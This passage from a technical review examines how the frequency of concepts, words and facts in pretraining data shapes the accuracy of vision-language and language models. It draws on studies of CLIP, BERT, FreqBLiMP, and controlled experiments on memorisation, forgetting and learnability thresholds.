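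They suspect that differences in difficulty explain much of the remaining variation in accuracy. ImageNet has one class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses", and no amount of extra data would enable a model to separate them reliably. Difficulty could also exaggerate the trend that Udandarao and colleagues found, because they pooled 17 classification tests. Some of these tests involve naming the exact model of an aircraft, which is rare in captions and hard to identify, while others involve choosing among ten common categories. Pooling them could produce a correlation between frequency and accuracy even if no single test showed one. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Parashar and colleagues found the trend within separate test sets.

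### Rebalancing and enlarging the data

If models do poorly on rare concepts because common ones dominate the training data, developers can rebalance the data. *PolyGen* (2026) describes a popular method. The developer chooses a limit *t* and keeps every caption for concepts that appear at most *t* times. For a more common concept, the chance of keeping each caption is *t* divided by the concept's count. With a limit of 30, for example, about 30 of a concept's 30,000 captions would remain. In *PolyGen*, this method and the removal of duplicates reduced 100 million generated captions to 13.1 million.

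The method can remove examples of common concepts but can't create examples of rare ones. Parashar and colleagues looked at the statistics for MetaCLIP, which used 500,000 search phrases and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each. The phrases averaged about 1,200 pairs, and more than half had fewer than 50. Balancing phrases also doesn't balance concepts, because "sneaker" and "running shoes" are separate phrases for much the same thing, and photographs of keyboards often include a computer mouse.

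Models trained on MetaCLIP do better on *Let It Wag!* than models trained on LAION-400M, a dataset of the same nominal size. A ViT-B-16 scores 46.5% when trained on MetaCLIP and 39.1% when trained on LAION-400M, a difference of 7.4 points, compared with 3.8 points on ImageNet. One would expect rebalancing to help more with rare concepts, and the other two networks trained on both datasets show the same pattern. But Udandarao and colleagues chose the test concepts for their low frequency in LAION-400M, which puts models trained on that dataset at a disadvantage.

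*From Head to Tail* (2025) reports a more direct comparison using LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. Rebalancing reduced the training data to 87% of its original size, and the resulting model did better on most of eleven tests. When generated examples were added to restore the original size, the average gain was 2.28 points. This gain is modest, and an average over general tests doesn't show how much of it came from rare concepts.

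Rebalancing has since become a normal part of preparing data. One training stage of *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) uses 85 million pictures, sampled with weights based on the inverse frequency of the concepts in each picture. For the image generator in *JoyAI-Image* (2026), the developers sorted pictures into about 285,000 categories. They kept every picture in categories with fewer than 100,000 pictures and removed some from the others. In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should choose the mix of concepts during training, to suit the task, instead of fixing it in advance. To make this possible, they labelled the concepts in 128 million image-text pairs.

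Developers can also keep adding data without rebalancing it. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) found that this did not make an image generator better at combining concepts, but it has improved results on some recognition tests. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 100 billion examples. Performance levelled off on common tests with mostly Western content. It improved more on tests of cultural diversity, which the researchers attribute to better coverage of rare concepts. It also improved in languages with little text on the web.

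This is roughly what a threshold model would predict, because the concepts in the common tests would already have enough examples. The study also found that filtering by quality can make the data less culturally diverse. Developers often use CLIP itself to discard pairs in which the caption doesn't seem to fit the picture. A CLIP model that doesn't recognise a regional dish may give its correct caption a low score, so the filter would discard examples that a new model needs to learn the dish.

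## Unseen object combinations and rare words in grammar tests

The log-linear results for CLIP concern one concept at a time, but most photographs show several objects, and many sentences combine words in ways that no training document does. Accuracy on new combinations directly tests generalisation, and a model can score well on them even if its accuracy depends heavily on frequency.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of kites and 60% of zebras, which are rarer in its training data. If it has to recognise both to find a picture of a zebra beside a kite, and the two chances are independent, it will find 54% of such pictures, whether or not any training picture showed the two together. With more zebras in the training data, it might recognise 90% of them too, and accuracy on the combination would rise to 81%. A model that had only memorised whole scenes would fail on every new combination, however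 common the parts. To tell these two models apart, researchers have to count the parts and the combination separately in the training data.

### Objects that never appear together in training

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, did this for retrieving pictures from captions and captions from pictures. They used two standard test sets, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, and counted how often each of 945 kinds of object appeared in each CLIP model's training data. As in the study by Udandarao and colleagues, an object counted only if the caption named it and the tagger found it in the picture.

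A test item was an unseen combination if each of its objects appeared somewhere in the training data but no single training pair contained all of them. Unseen combinations made up 17–44% of the items in text-to-image retrieval and 89–98% in image-to-text retrieval, depending on the training dataset. The researchers attribute the difference to background objects, which captions mention inconsistently.

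They summarised the frequencies of an item's objects with the geometric mean, the *n*-th root of the product of *n* counts. For counts of 100 and 10,000, it is √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000, while the ordinary average is 5,050. If the rarer object's count rises to 1,000, the geometric mean roughly triples to 3,162, but the ordinary average rises only to 5,500. The geometric mean therefore gives rare objects much more influence, which makes sense if the model has to recognise every object.

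The researchers scored each item as 1 if the correct match was among the model's top results and 0 otherwise. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the probability of success from the geometric mean. In text-to-image retrieval, accuracy on unseen combinations was close to accuracy on seen ones. The difference was slightly larger in image-to-text retrieval. In both directions, accuracy on unseen combinations rose with the geometric mean and levelled off only near 100%. This held for models trained on datasets ranging from CC-3M to LAION-400M.

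This is what the zebra-and-kite example predicts, and Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns objects independently and can recombine them. However, a model can sometimes pass the test by recognizing only one of the objects. Suppose the caption describes a zebra beside a kite and only eight of the 5,000 pictures contain a zebra. A model that ignores the kite could rank those eight first and still succeed, because the main results count a match anywhere in the top ten. The researchers found similar trends when only the top result counted, so matching a single object is unlikely to explain all of the results.

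But a model can return a perfect top result without understanding how the objects relate. Wiedemer and colleagues justify the geometric mean by describing a simple search engine that finds pictures with one object and then filters them for the other. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) reports that models can score well on standard retrieval tests even after researchers remove information about word order.

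Some of the "unseen" combinations were probably in the training data too. The study does not estimate how many co-occurrences its method misses, but the share missed rises quickly with the number of objects. Suppose each object in a picture has a 50% chance of being both named in the caption and tagged, independently of the others. If ten training pictures contain all the objects, the chance of missing all ten is about 6% for two objects, 26% for three and 73% for five. The very high share of unseen combinations in image-to-text retrieval may therefore come largely from long lists of background objects. A set of three objects also counts as unseen even if each pair of them often appears together. As with single concepts, a count of zero is more credible in a small dataset, so I find the similar results for CC-3M more convincing than those for LAION-400M.

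### When the combination matters

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the frequency of a combination does affect CLIP's accuracy. They measured how strongly two words are associated in the captions of LAION-400M by their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*))]

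Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a caption contains both words. If each word is in one caption in a thousand, the two would appear together by chance in one in a million. If they appear together in one in 100,000, the ratio is 10. Dividing by the single-word probabilities keeps a pair from scoring low just because its words are rare.

The researchers generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet class with another object, and had CLIP name the class. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pictures with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, though this must be between group averages, not single pictures.

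An image generator might draw unusual pairs badly, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The gap was still 10 points. Larger CLIP models reduced the gap on the generated pictures only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

These results are inconsistent with a model that recognises each object independently of its surroundings. They don't show that CLIP fails to generalise, because an object that often appears with another can help identify it. A saddle, for example, makes it more likely that a blurry animal is a horse. The two studies are compatible if the effect of the combination is moderate, since Qu and Xie compared the most and least strongly associated objects, while Wiedemer and colleagues compared all seen and unseen combinations.

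CLIP does much worse when it has to connect features to the right objects, such as when distinguishing a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a two-object scene from a list of the objects' features, then tested them on objects with new combinations of features. Once the networks had trained on more than 30% of the possible objects, individual features could be identified from the predicted vectors with over 80% accuracy. For CLIP's image vectors, accuracy on whole objects never exceeded 20%. The researchers conclude that CLIP combines features differently from case to case, which amounts to memorising objects.

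This limit isn't inherent in models of this type. Uselis and colleagues trained similar models from scratch on synthetic scenes and tested them only on objects left out of training. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to train on about half of them to reach high accuracy on the rest. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough in most cases. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share rose from 30% to 40%. The variety of the training data seems to matter as well as the amount. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), models did better on unseen combinations when they were trained on more values of each feature, even though each value appeared in the same number of combinations.

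CLIP can therefore recognise objects in unfamiliar combinations. The retrieval results don't show that it can tell which object in an image is red, and Wiedemer and colleagues expected such cases to be less predictable.

### Verb frequency and agreement

Grammar is useful for studying new combinations because a rule can apply to any suitable word. Researchers usually test grammar with minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one respect and only one is grammatical. An example is "The section adds nothing" and "The section add nothing". A model gets the item right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

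Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, used subject-verb pairs to study BERT, an early Google model that predicts missing words. They trained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, so they knew which subjects and verbs had appeared together. On natural sentences, the error rate was 3.3% for pairs that appeared in training and 8.8% for pairs that did not. On grammatical nonsense sentences, which offer fewer clues, the rates were 15.6% and 17.6%, respectively. A model that had only memorised pairs would have had to guess on the unseen ones, getting about half wrong.

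Yet verb frequency had a strong effect. The researchers removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, then put back between 1 and 10,000 examples of each singular and plural form and trained a new model each time. Errors fell steadily as the number of examples rose. The amount of training text changed by less than 1%, so the added examples almost certainly caused the improvement.

To find out why, Wei and colleagues trained classifiers to predict two things from BERT's internal vectors: whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb, and whether a given verb form was singular or plural. The first classifier was equally accurate at all verb frequencies, but the second was less accurate on rare verbs. Together, their errors roughly matched BERT's agreement errors. This is consistent with BERT having learned the general rule but not reliably encoding whether a rare verb form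 is singular or plural. Its accuracy would then depend on frequency because applying the rule requires the number of each verb form, which BERT learns word by word.

A second frequency effect doesn't fit this explanation. When Wei and colleagues added examples of one form and kept the number of examples of the other fixed, BERT made more errors on sentences where the other form was correct, although the classifier could still identify that form as singular or plural as well as before. In the unaltered data, BERT got 62.5% of nonsense sentences wrong when the competing form was at least 16 times as common as the correct one, compared with 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common. Wei and colleagues could not tell whether BERT had learned the rule in these cases but frequency overrode it, or whether BERT had not learned the rule. McCoy and colleagues later found a similar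 preference for familiar answers in ciphers.

### Rare words in current models

In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested much larger models on a much wider range of grammar. They rebuilt BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs covering 67 types of English construction, with common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. They measured word frequency on the Zipf scale, where 3 means about one occurrence per million words and each additional point means ten times as many. Common words ranged from 3.5 to 5.5, rare ones from 2.4 to 3.2 and very rare ones from 1.2 to 2.2. Each construction had 1,000 pairs at each frequency level.

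The frequencies came from general word lists, not from the models' own training data. But all the models gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, so the lists probably reflected what was rare for the models too. Accuracy hardly changed:

| Model | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% |
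| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% |

The median very rare word was about 160 times less frequent than the median common one. Gemma 4 31B had the largest drop in accuracy, 2.6 points, or a little over 1 point for each tenfold drop in word frequency. In BLOOM's trivia results, accuracy rose about 10 points with each tenfold increase in relevant documents. The comparison is loose because guessing already gives 50% on minimal pairs, but rare words clearly matter much less for grammar as a whole than rare facts do for trivia.

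Familiar word combinations can't explain most of this accuracy. White and Arase extracted pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, and looked them up in a large corpus of American English. Of the pairs from the very rare sentences, 86.3% never appeared in the corpus, compared with 9.3% of those from the original BLiMP. Average accuracy differed by only 3.7 points between the two sets of sentences.

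However, the average hides large drops in some constructions. The researchers also asked models directly whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes". Averaged over six models, the results for selected constructions were:

| Construction | Accuracy with common words | Change with very rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Matching "himself" or "herself" to the right person in a two-part sentence | 90.5% | −17.9 points |
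| Passive sentences (first type) | 91.4% | −15.1 points |
| Leaving out a verb's object | 87.0% | −14.4 points |
| Gender of "himself" or "herself" | 97.9% | −8.5 points |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 82.3% | +5.0 points |

In one very rare pair, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is acceptable and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not. Telling them apart requires knowing how to form a passive and also that "readjust" takes an object while "flounce" normally doesn't. Similarly, matching "himself" to "widower" requires knowing that a widower is a man. Agreement usually depends on visible endings, so it requires less information about the particular word. White and Arase suggest that rare words can even help by removing misleading associations between common ones.

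People also had trouble with the very rare words. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs. In constructions chosen mainly because the models did worse with rarer words, the speakers' accuracy on the pairs they answered fell from 97.7% to 87.7%, and they were undecided about twice as often. In constructions where the models were stable, the speakers' accuracy stayed near 98%. Keeping only items that at least two speakers got right reduced the models' drop in the declining constructions from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so unclear items account for part of the decline but not all of it.

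### Looking up similar sentences

If a model has learned too little about a rare word, retrieving examples from its training text might help. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, 2026) tested this by storing the model's internal vector at each position in the text, along with the word that came next. During the test, the method finds the 16 stored vectors closest to the current one and makes a second prediction from the words that followed them. The final probability is a weighted average, with 25% of the weight on this prediction and 75% on the model's own.

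They tested GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a smaller GPT-2 trained on 50 million words of child-directed text. For GPT-2 XL, the results were:

| Construction | Common words | Common words, with lookup | Rare words | Rare words, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 96% | 95% | 71% | 83% |
| Questions with "who", "what" etc. | 93% | 93% | 69% | 74% |
| Relative clauses | 89% | 95% | 41% | 70% |

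Lookup reduced the gap between common and rare words in all three constructions but didn't close it. The smaller model showed the same pattern. Examples with the same grammatical structure helped most, while examples that were similar only in meaning mostly didn't help. The gain on rare words therefore seems to come largely from seeing the construction again, not from learning what an unfamiliar word means.

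The initial gaps of 24 to 48 points are far larger than those in FreqBLiMP. GPT-2 is much older and weaker than the models in that study, but how the test items were made may also matter. Liu and Kim sorted existing items by word frequency, so items with rare words could differ from the others in other ways, whereas White and Arase rebuilt the same constructions with different words. GPT-2 XL's 41% on relative clauses is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests something in those items leads the model to prefer the wrong sentence.

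### Word frequency and surprisal

Surprisal, like accuracy, can measure how much a model relies on frequency. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word after the preceding text. A model that ignored context would assign high surprisal to rare words everywhere, while one that used context well would assign low surprisal to "widower" after a sentence about a man whose wife had died.

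Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, measured surprisal for 15,155 words used as metaphors and counted how often the same words appeared in the Pythia models' training data. The rank correlation between surprisal and rarity fell from 0.61 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 0.44 in the largest (12 billion). All the models trained on the same text, so differences in data can't explain the fall.

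In the smallest model, the correlation peaked at 0.95 after 128 training steps, when the model had apparently learned little beyond how common each word is, then fell to about 0.6 as the model learned to use context. Momen and Zarrieß studied only metaphors. A weaker correlation with surprisal also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller accuracy gap. In FreqBLiMP, the larger Gemma and Qwen models lost more accuracy on very rare words than the smaller ones did.

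### Learning a rare construction from common ones

Grammatical constructions, like words, can be rare. English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but "a beautiful five days" is also acceptable, even though "a" usually goes with a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 examples of this construction in a training corpus of 100 million words, or about one in every 5,000 utterances. They trained small language models on this corpus and on altered versions of it.

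The models had to prefer a correct phrase to four corrupted ones, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random guessing would get all four comparisons right 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% right on new examples. Accuracy fell to 47% when the researchers removed every example they had detected from the training corpus. Direct exposure to the construction clearly helped, but the models could learn much of it without that exposure.

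A model might score above 6.25% for reasons unrelated to this construction, so the researchers made a stricter comparison. They replaced the examples with an invented word order, as in "five beautiful a days", and trained models on the result. These models got only 37% right on the invented order, even though they had trained on it, and about 43% on the real construction, which they had not seen in training. The researchers also left 300 examples of an invented order in an otherwise similar corpus to check whether a few undetected examples could explain the results. This made almost no difference.

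The models seem to have learned from related phrases. "A few days" also puts "a" before a plural noun, and "five miles is a long way" treats a plural measurement as singular. When Misra and Mahowald also removed phrases like these, the models gave the unseen construction lower scores. Removing a large random part of the corpus had a smaller effect. A count of the exact construction would have been zero for some of these models, even though their training data contained plenty of relevant evidence.

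The variety of examples also mattered. The researchers split the original examples into two halves of 1,224, one with a wide range of words and one with more repetition. Models trained on the more varied half generally gave higher scores to new examples, although varying only the number made little difference. The two halves had the same pretraining frequency, so frequency alone could not have predicted the difference in scores.

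## Experiments that control how often a fact is seen

To separate frequency from everything else that makes common facts easier for a model, researchers can invent facts, choose how many times each one appears in the training text, and test the model afterwards. If they assign the counts at random, facts seen 100 times are on average no shorter or easier to guess than facts seen once, so a difference in accuracy can be attributed to the number of exposures.

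The counts are also exact, because every inserted text states the fact. Researchers can set them to any value, whereas Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment compared only the original count with zero.

### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person has a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. The employer determines the city of work, and a program draws the other details independently from fixed lists, such as 300 universities and 100 subjects. The program then writes six sentences, each from one of 50 templates, and shuffles them. Even after 1,000 exposures to a person's details, the model is unlikely to have trained on the same text twice.

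Because the details are random, the amount of information in them is known. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂(*n*) bits, so the university is worth about 8.2 bits and the birth date about 16. All the details of one person come to 47.6 bits. The number of bits a model has stored is at least roughly

*N* × [log₂(*N*₀ / e^*p*₁) + log₂(*S*₀ / e^*p*₂)]

Here *N* is the number of people, *N*₀ the number of possible names (160 million) and *S*₀ the number of possible combinations of details. The losses *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the right names and details. If the model gives the right details a probability of 1, *p*₂ is 0 and each person adds the full 47.6 bits. If it gives every combination the same probability, e^*p*₂ equals *S*₀ and the details add nothing. Partial knowledge also counts. A model that divides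 its probability equally among three universities, including the right one, has stored 6.6 of the 8.2 bits for that detail, although it would name the right university only a third of the time.

A model's capacity ratio is the number of bits it stores divided by its number of parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each person, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth or width. After 100 exposures, the best stored at least 1 bit per parameter. A million biographies contain about 55 million bits, including the names. A model of about 30 million parameters could therefore learn nearly all of this information in 1,000 exposures, but would miss much of it after 100.

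A tenfold rise in exposures therefore roughly doubled how much a model could store. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because every person appeared equally often and cutting the exposures to a tenth also cut the training run to a tenth of its length. In a normal corpus, one fact may appear 100 times and another a million times.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. If they are roughly right, BLOOM's 176 billion parameters had enough total space for the rare facts it failed to recall, though that space also had to hold what it learned from the rest of its training text.

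### Gains and forgetting between exposures

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts through a realistic training run. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from saved checkpoints and inserted 120 passages, written by GPT-4, about fictional subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared ten times with identical wording, forty appeared ten times with different wordings, and forty appeared once. Repetitions were 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens. Training then continued on ordinary text for 1,500 steps.

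Each passage had 15 test sentences that ended in a particular phrase. Five came directly from the passage, five were paraphrases and five required combining several of its statements. At each step, the researchers measured the log probability that the model gave to the final phrase, which can reveal changes far too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

The log probability rose soon after each exposure and then fell. The rise was largest for copied sentences and smallest for those that combined statements. The first exposure added the most, and later ones added roughly equal amounts. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. But a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on about 170 billion, so longer training had not made the model learn new facts faster. Chang and colleagues suggest that more data helps because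 the model encounters more facts often enough to retain them.

Forgetting was quick at first and then slowed. After the last exposure, the share of the gain that disappeared between steps *t*₁ and *t*₂ was approximately

*a* × log₁₀(*t*₂ / *t*₁)

For copied sentences and identical passages, *a* was about 0.25 in the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. About a quarter of the peak gain therefore disappeared between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Extrapolating this trend suggests that the whole gain would vanish after about 105 billion tokens, but the researchers observed only about 6 billion tokens of training after the last exposure.

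Forgetting also depended on the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update. Reducing it from 2,048 to 128 lowered the estimated point of complete forgetting to about 3 billion tokens. The difference is much smaller when measured in updates, about 11,000 for the smaller batch and 25,000 for the larger, because smaller batches require more updates for the same amount of text.

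### Why a fact can be too rare to learn

These measurements suggest how a model could train on a fact many times and never learn it. Each exposure makes the answer a little more probable. Updates on other text then undo part of this gain, and they undo more of it when exposures are further apart. If enough of the gain remains when the fact next appears, the gains accumulate until the right answer becomes more probable than its competitors. Otherwise, each exposure mostly restores the probability lost since the previous one.

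Suppose each exposure adds 1 unit of log probability and the model needs 4 units to answer correctly. Suppose also that it keeps a fixed share of its total gain until the next exposure. These invented rates give the following totals just after an exposure:

| Share kept between exposures | After 1 exposure | After 5 | After 20 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 5 |
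| 50% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The upper limit is 1 / (1 − share kept). If the model keeps 90% between exposures, it can answer after five exposures, and if it keeps 80%, it needs eight. At 50%, it never gets past 2 units, which is too little to answer. More exposures don't help in that case unless the interval between them is shorter.

Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest interval between appearances of a fact at which a model can still learn it. If the threshold were 105 billion tokens, a fact would have to appear more than about 57 times, evenly spaced, in a corpus of 6 trillion tokens. Doubling the corpus with more text of the same kind would double the fact's count but leave the interval unchanged, so the fact would be no easier to learn. Adding text that mentions the fact more often would shorten the interval.

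The threshold is a hypothesis, because the researchers did not test different intervals around it or check whether the model could produce the answers. Real exposures also come in clusters, and text on related subjects may slow forgetting. The table probably also exaggerates how much of the old gains is lost, since the measured forgetting slowed over time. Near the end of training, when updates are smaller, *a* fell to 0.20 for identical passages and copied sentences.

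### The same number of copies in a larger corpus

If forgetting works this way, a fixed number of copies should have less effect in a larger corpus. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on either 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies, conversations and test questions, and randomly assigned each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for smaller sets. Together, the inserted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

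With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly all the tests than the one trained on 100 billion, so the number of copies can't be all that matters. The design would also allow comparing the two models when the copies make up nearly the same share of the corpus, with 16 copies in 100 billion tokens and 64 in 500 billion.

The timing of the copies also mattered. Wei and colleagues trained additional 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the texts during only part of the run. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not retained them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model whose copies were spread over the whole run. Forgetting can explain this difference, but the number of copies and their share of the corpus cannot, because they were the same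 in both cases.

Wei and colleagues expected models to memorise passages from popular books better, because other web pages discuss those books. But with the number of copies held equal, popularity made no noticeable difference in the smaller model and only a slight one in the larger. This supports the view that repetition itself helps, at least for memorising a passage.

Allen-Zhu and Li had separated count from share in another way. They made the biographies they wanted a model to learn one-eighth of the training text and filled the rest with biographies of other people. They then compared the capacity left for the useful facts with the capacity after 100 exposures and no other text:

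| Remaining seven-eighths | Exposures to each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million other people | 100 | About 20 times lower |
| 100 million other people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million other people | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 100 million other people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 1,000 other people | 100 | Unchanged |
| 100 million other people, with a marker before each useful biography | 100 | 2 times lower |

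In the first row, the useful facts had as many exposures as before but made up a smaller share of the text, and capacity fell sharply. The next three rows show that the number of exposures still mattered when the share was fixed. The fifth row has the same number of exposures and the same share as the first, but the other text did no harm. It repeated facts about only 1,000 people, which the model could learn quickly. The damage in the first row came from a huge number of other facts, most of which appeared less than once on average.

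The final row suggests why the source of a text may matter. The marker, which worked like a web address placed before every Wikipedia paragraph, helped the model learn more from the marked biographies than from the rest. A fact mentioned 100 times on a recognisable reference site might therefore be easier to learn than one mentioned 100 times on random pages, even though a simple count would treat them as equal.

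### Sudden thresholds as the mixture changes

Learning can change abruptly as a dataset's share of the training text rises. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models on a mix of invented biographies and web text. In one series of runs, a 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mix. Accuracy stayed near zero when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, and began to rise steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% when the share was 40%.

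Gu and colleagues extended the smaller model's training to 512 billion tokens with biographies at 20% of the mixture, or about 3,000 exposures per person, and accuracy was still near zero, so too little training doesn't explain the failures. The model also had enough capacity in principle, since the biographies would contain about 15 million bits at 47.6 bits each, and a 70-million-parameter model could store about 140 million by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. The transition also appeared in the model's loss, so it isn't an artefact of scoring each answer as right or wrong.

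Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for capacity. An ideal learner uses each unit of capacity where it lowers the average loss most. Storing one bit of a fact that appears with frequency *f* lowers the loss by about *f*. If the loss on web text falls with model size *M* as *A* × *M*^−α, one more unit of capacity for web text lowers the loss by *A*α × *M*^−(α + 1). The fact is worth storing only if *f* is larger, so the threshold is

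*f* (threshold) ∝ 1 / *M*^(α + 1)

Larger models have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so rarer facts become worth storing. From the web-text loss, the researchers estimated α at 0.283, which predicts that the frequency needed to learn a fact falls with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.283. They then trained models on 10,000 biographies with widely varying frequencies and found, for each model size, the frequency below which accuracy first dropped under 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, so a model with ten times as many parameters could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

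Differences in model size and test difficulty help reconcile two results that look contradictory. In the run with 3,000 exposures, each person appeared about once every 170 million tokens, and the 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing. In the Hubble experiment, each biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens, or about once every 6 billion, yet the 8-billion-parameter model completed missing details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. The Hubble model was over a hundred times larger, and its test was easier because the copies were identical and the prompt gave more help.

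When a model must see a fact a minimum number of times to learn it, discarding some of the data can raise accuracy. Gu and colleagues found that a 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies, even when the biographies made up as much as 30% of the training mixture. When they kept a random half of the biographies and left the share of the mixture unchanged, each remaining person appeared twice as often, and accuracy over the full set rose to 37.5%. When they kept 62.5% instead, accuracy was near zero because each person appeared too rarely.

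In other experiments, accuracy rises gradually with exposure. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes 360-million-parameter models trained with invented facts that appeared at different rates. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose rapidly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper suggests that studies of natural text may find slower learning because they count documents that mention an entity without stating the fact. Kandpal and colleagues confirmed this counting problem in their own check.

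Average accuracy can rise gradually even if each fact has its own exposure threshold, as the invented example with visual concepts showed. Gu and colleagues found sharp transitions using facts of uniform format and difficulty, but they expect less abrupt ones in mixed real data such as Wikipedia. *Rewriting History* (2025) gives some evidence that real facts differ in how much exposure they need. Adding documents relevant to a fact consistently promoted learning and removing them suppressed it, but some facts remained unlearned after additions and others were still learned after removals.

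### Repeating a text or rewording it

A fact's count can rise because one page exists in many copies or because many writers state the fact in their own words. Chang and colleagues found that identical copies produced larger immediate gains than reworded passages but were forgotten faster, and both ended at a similar level. In the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the forgetting rate *a*, measured on copied sentences, was 0.25 with identical passages and 0.21 with reworded ones. Rewording did not improve retention in every model, however. The 1-billion-parameter model at the same stage forgot the reworded passages slightly faster, at 0.26 compared with 0.24.

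*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports a similar dependence on model size. Performance improved with exact repetition up to about 20 exposures, then levelled off and later fell sharply as the model overfitted. Paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures in models with at least 7 billion parameters, but slightly reduced performance at 1 billion. With larger batches, exact repetition became more stable and nearly matched paraphrasing, probably because each update contained more unrelated text.

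More exposures can make recall worse. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model continued training for 100 passes over documents about a set of entities. Recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while the model's predictions of the documents kept improving before levelling off. The repetition was more concentrated than in ordinary pretraining, where billions of other tokens separate the copies. Still, low loss on a text evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about it.

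Rewording a fact in the training data seems to matter most for whether a model can recall it when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li cite their earlier finding that models trained on one fixed biography per person could memorise it but answer almost no questions about the details. Models trained on varied biographies could answer questions about some people after further training on questions about others. Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model was better at recalling details from a name alone after seeing many paraphrases than after seeing the same number of identical copies. However, inserting paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, did not enable the models to answer the original questions.

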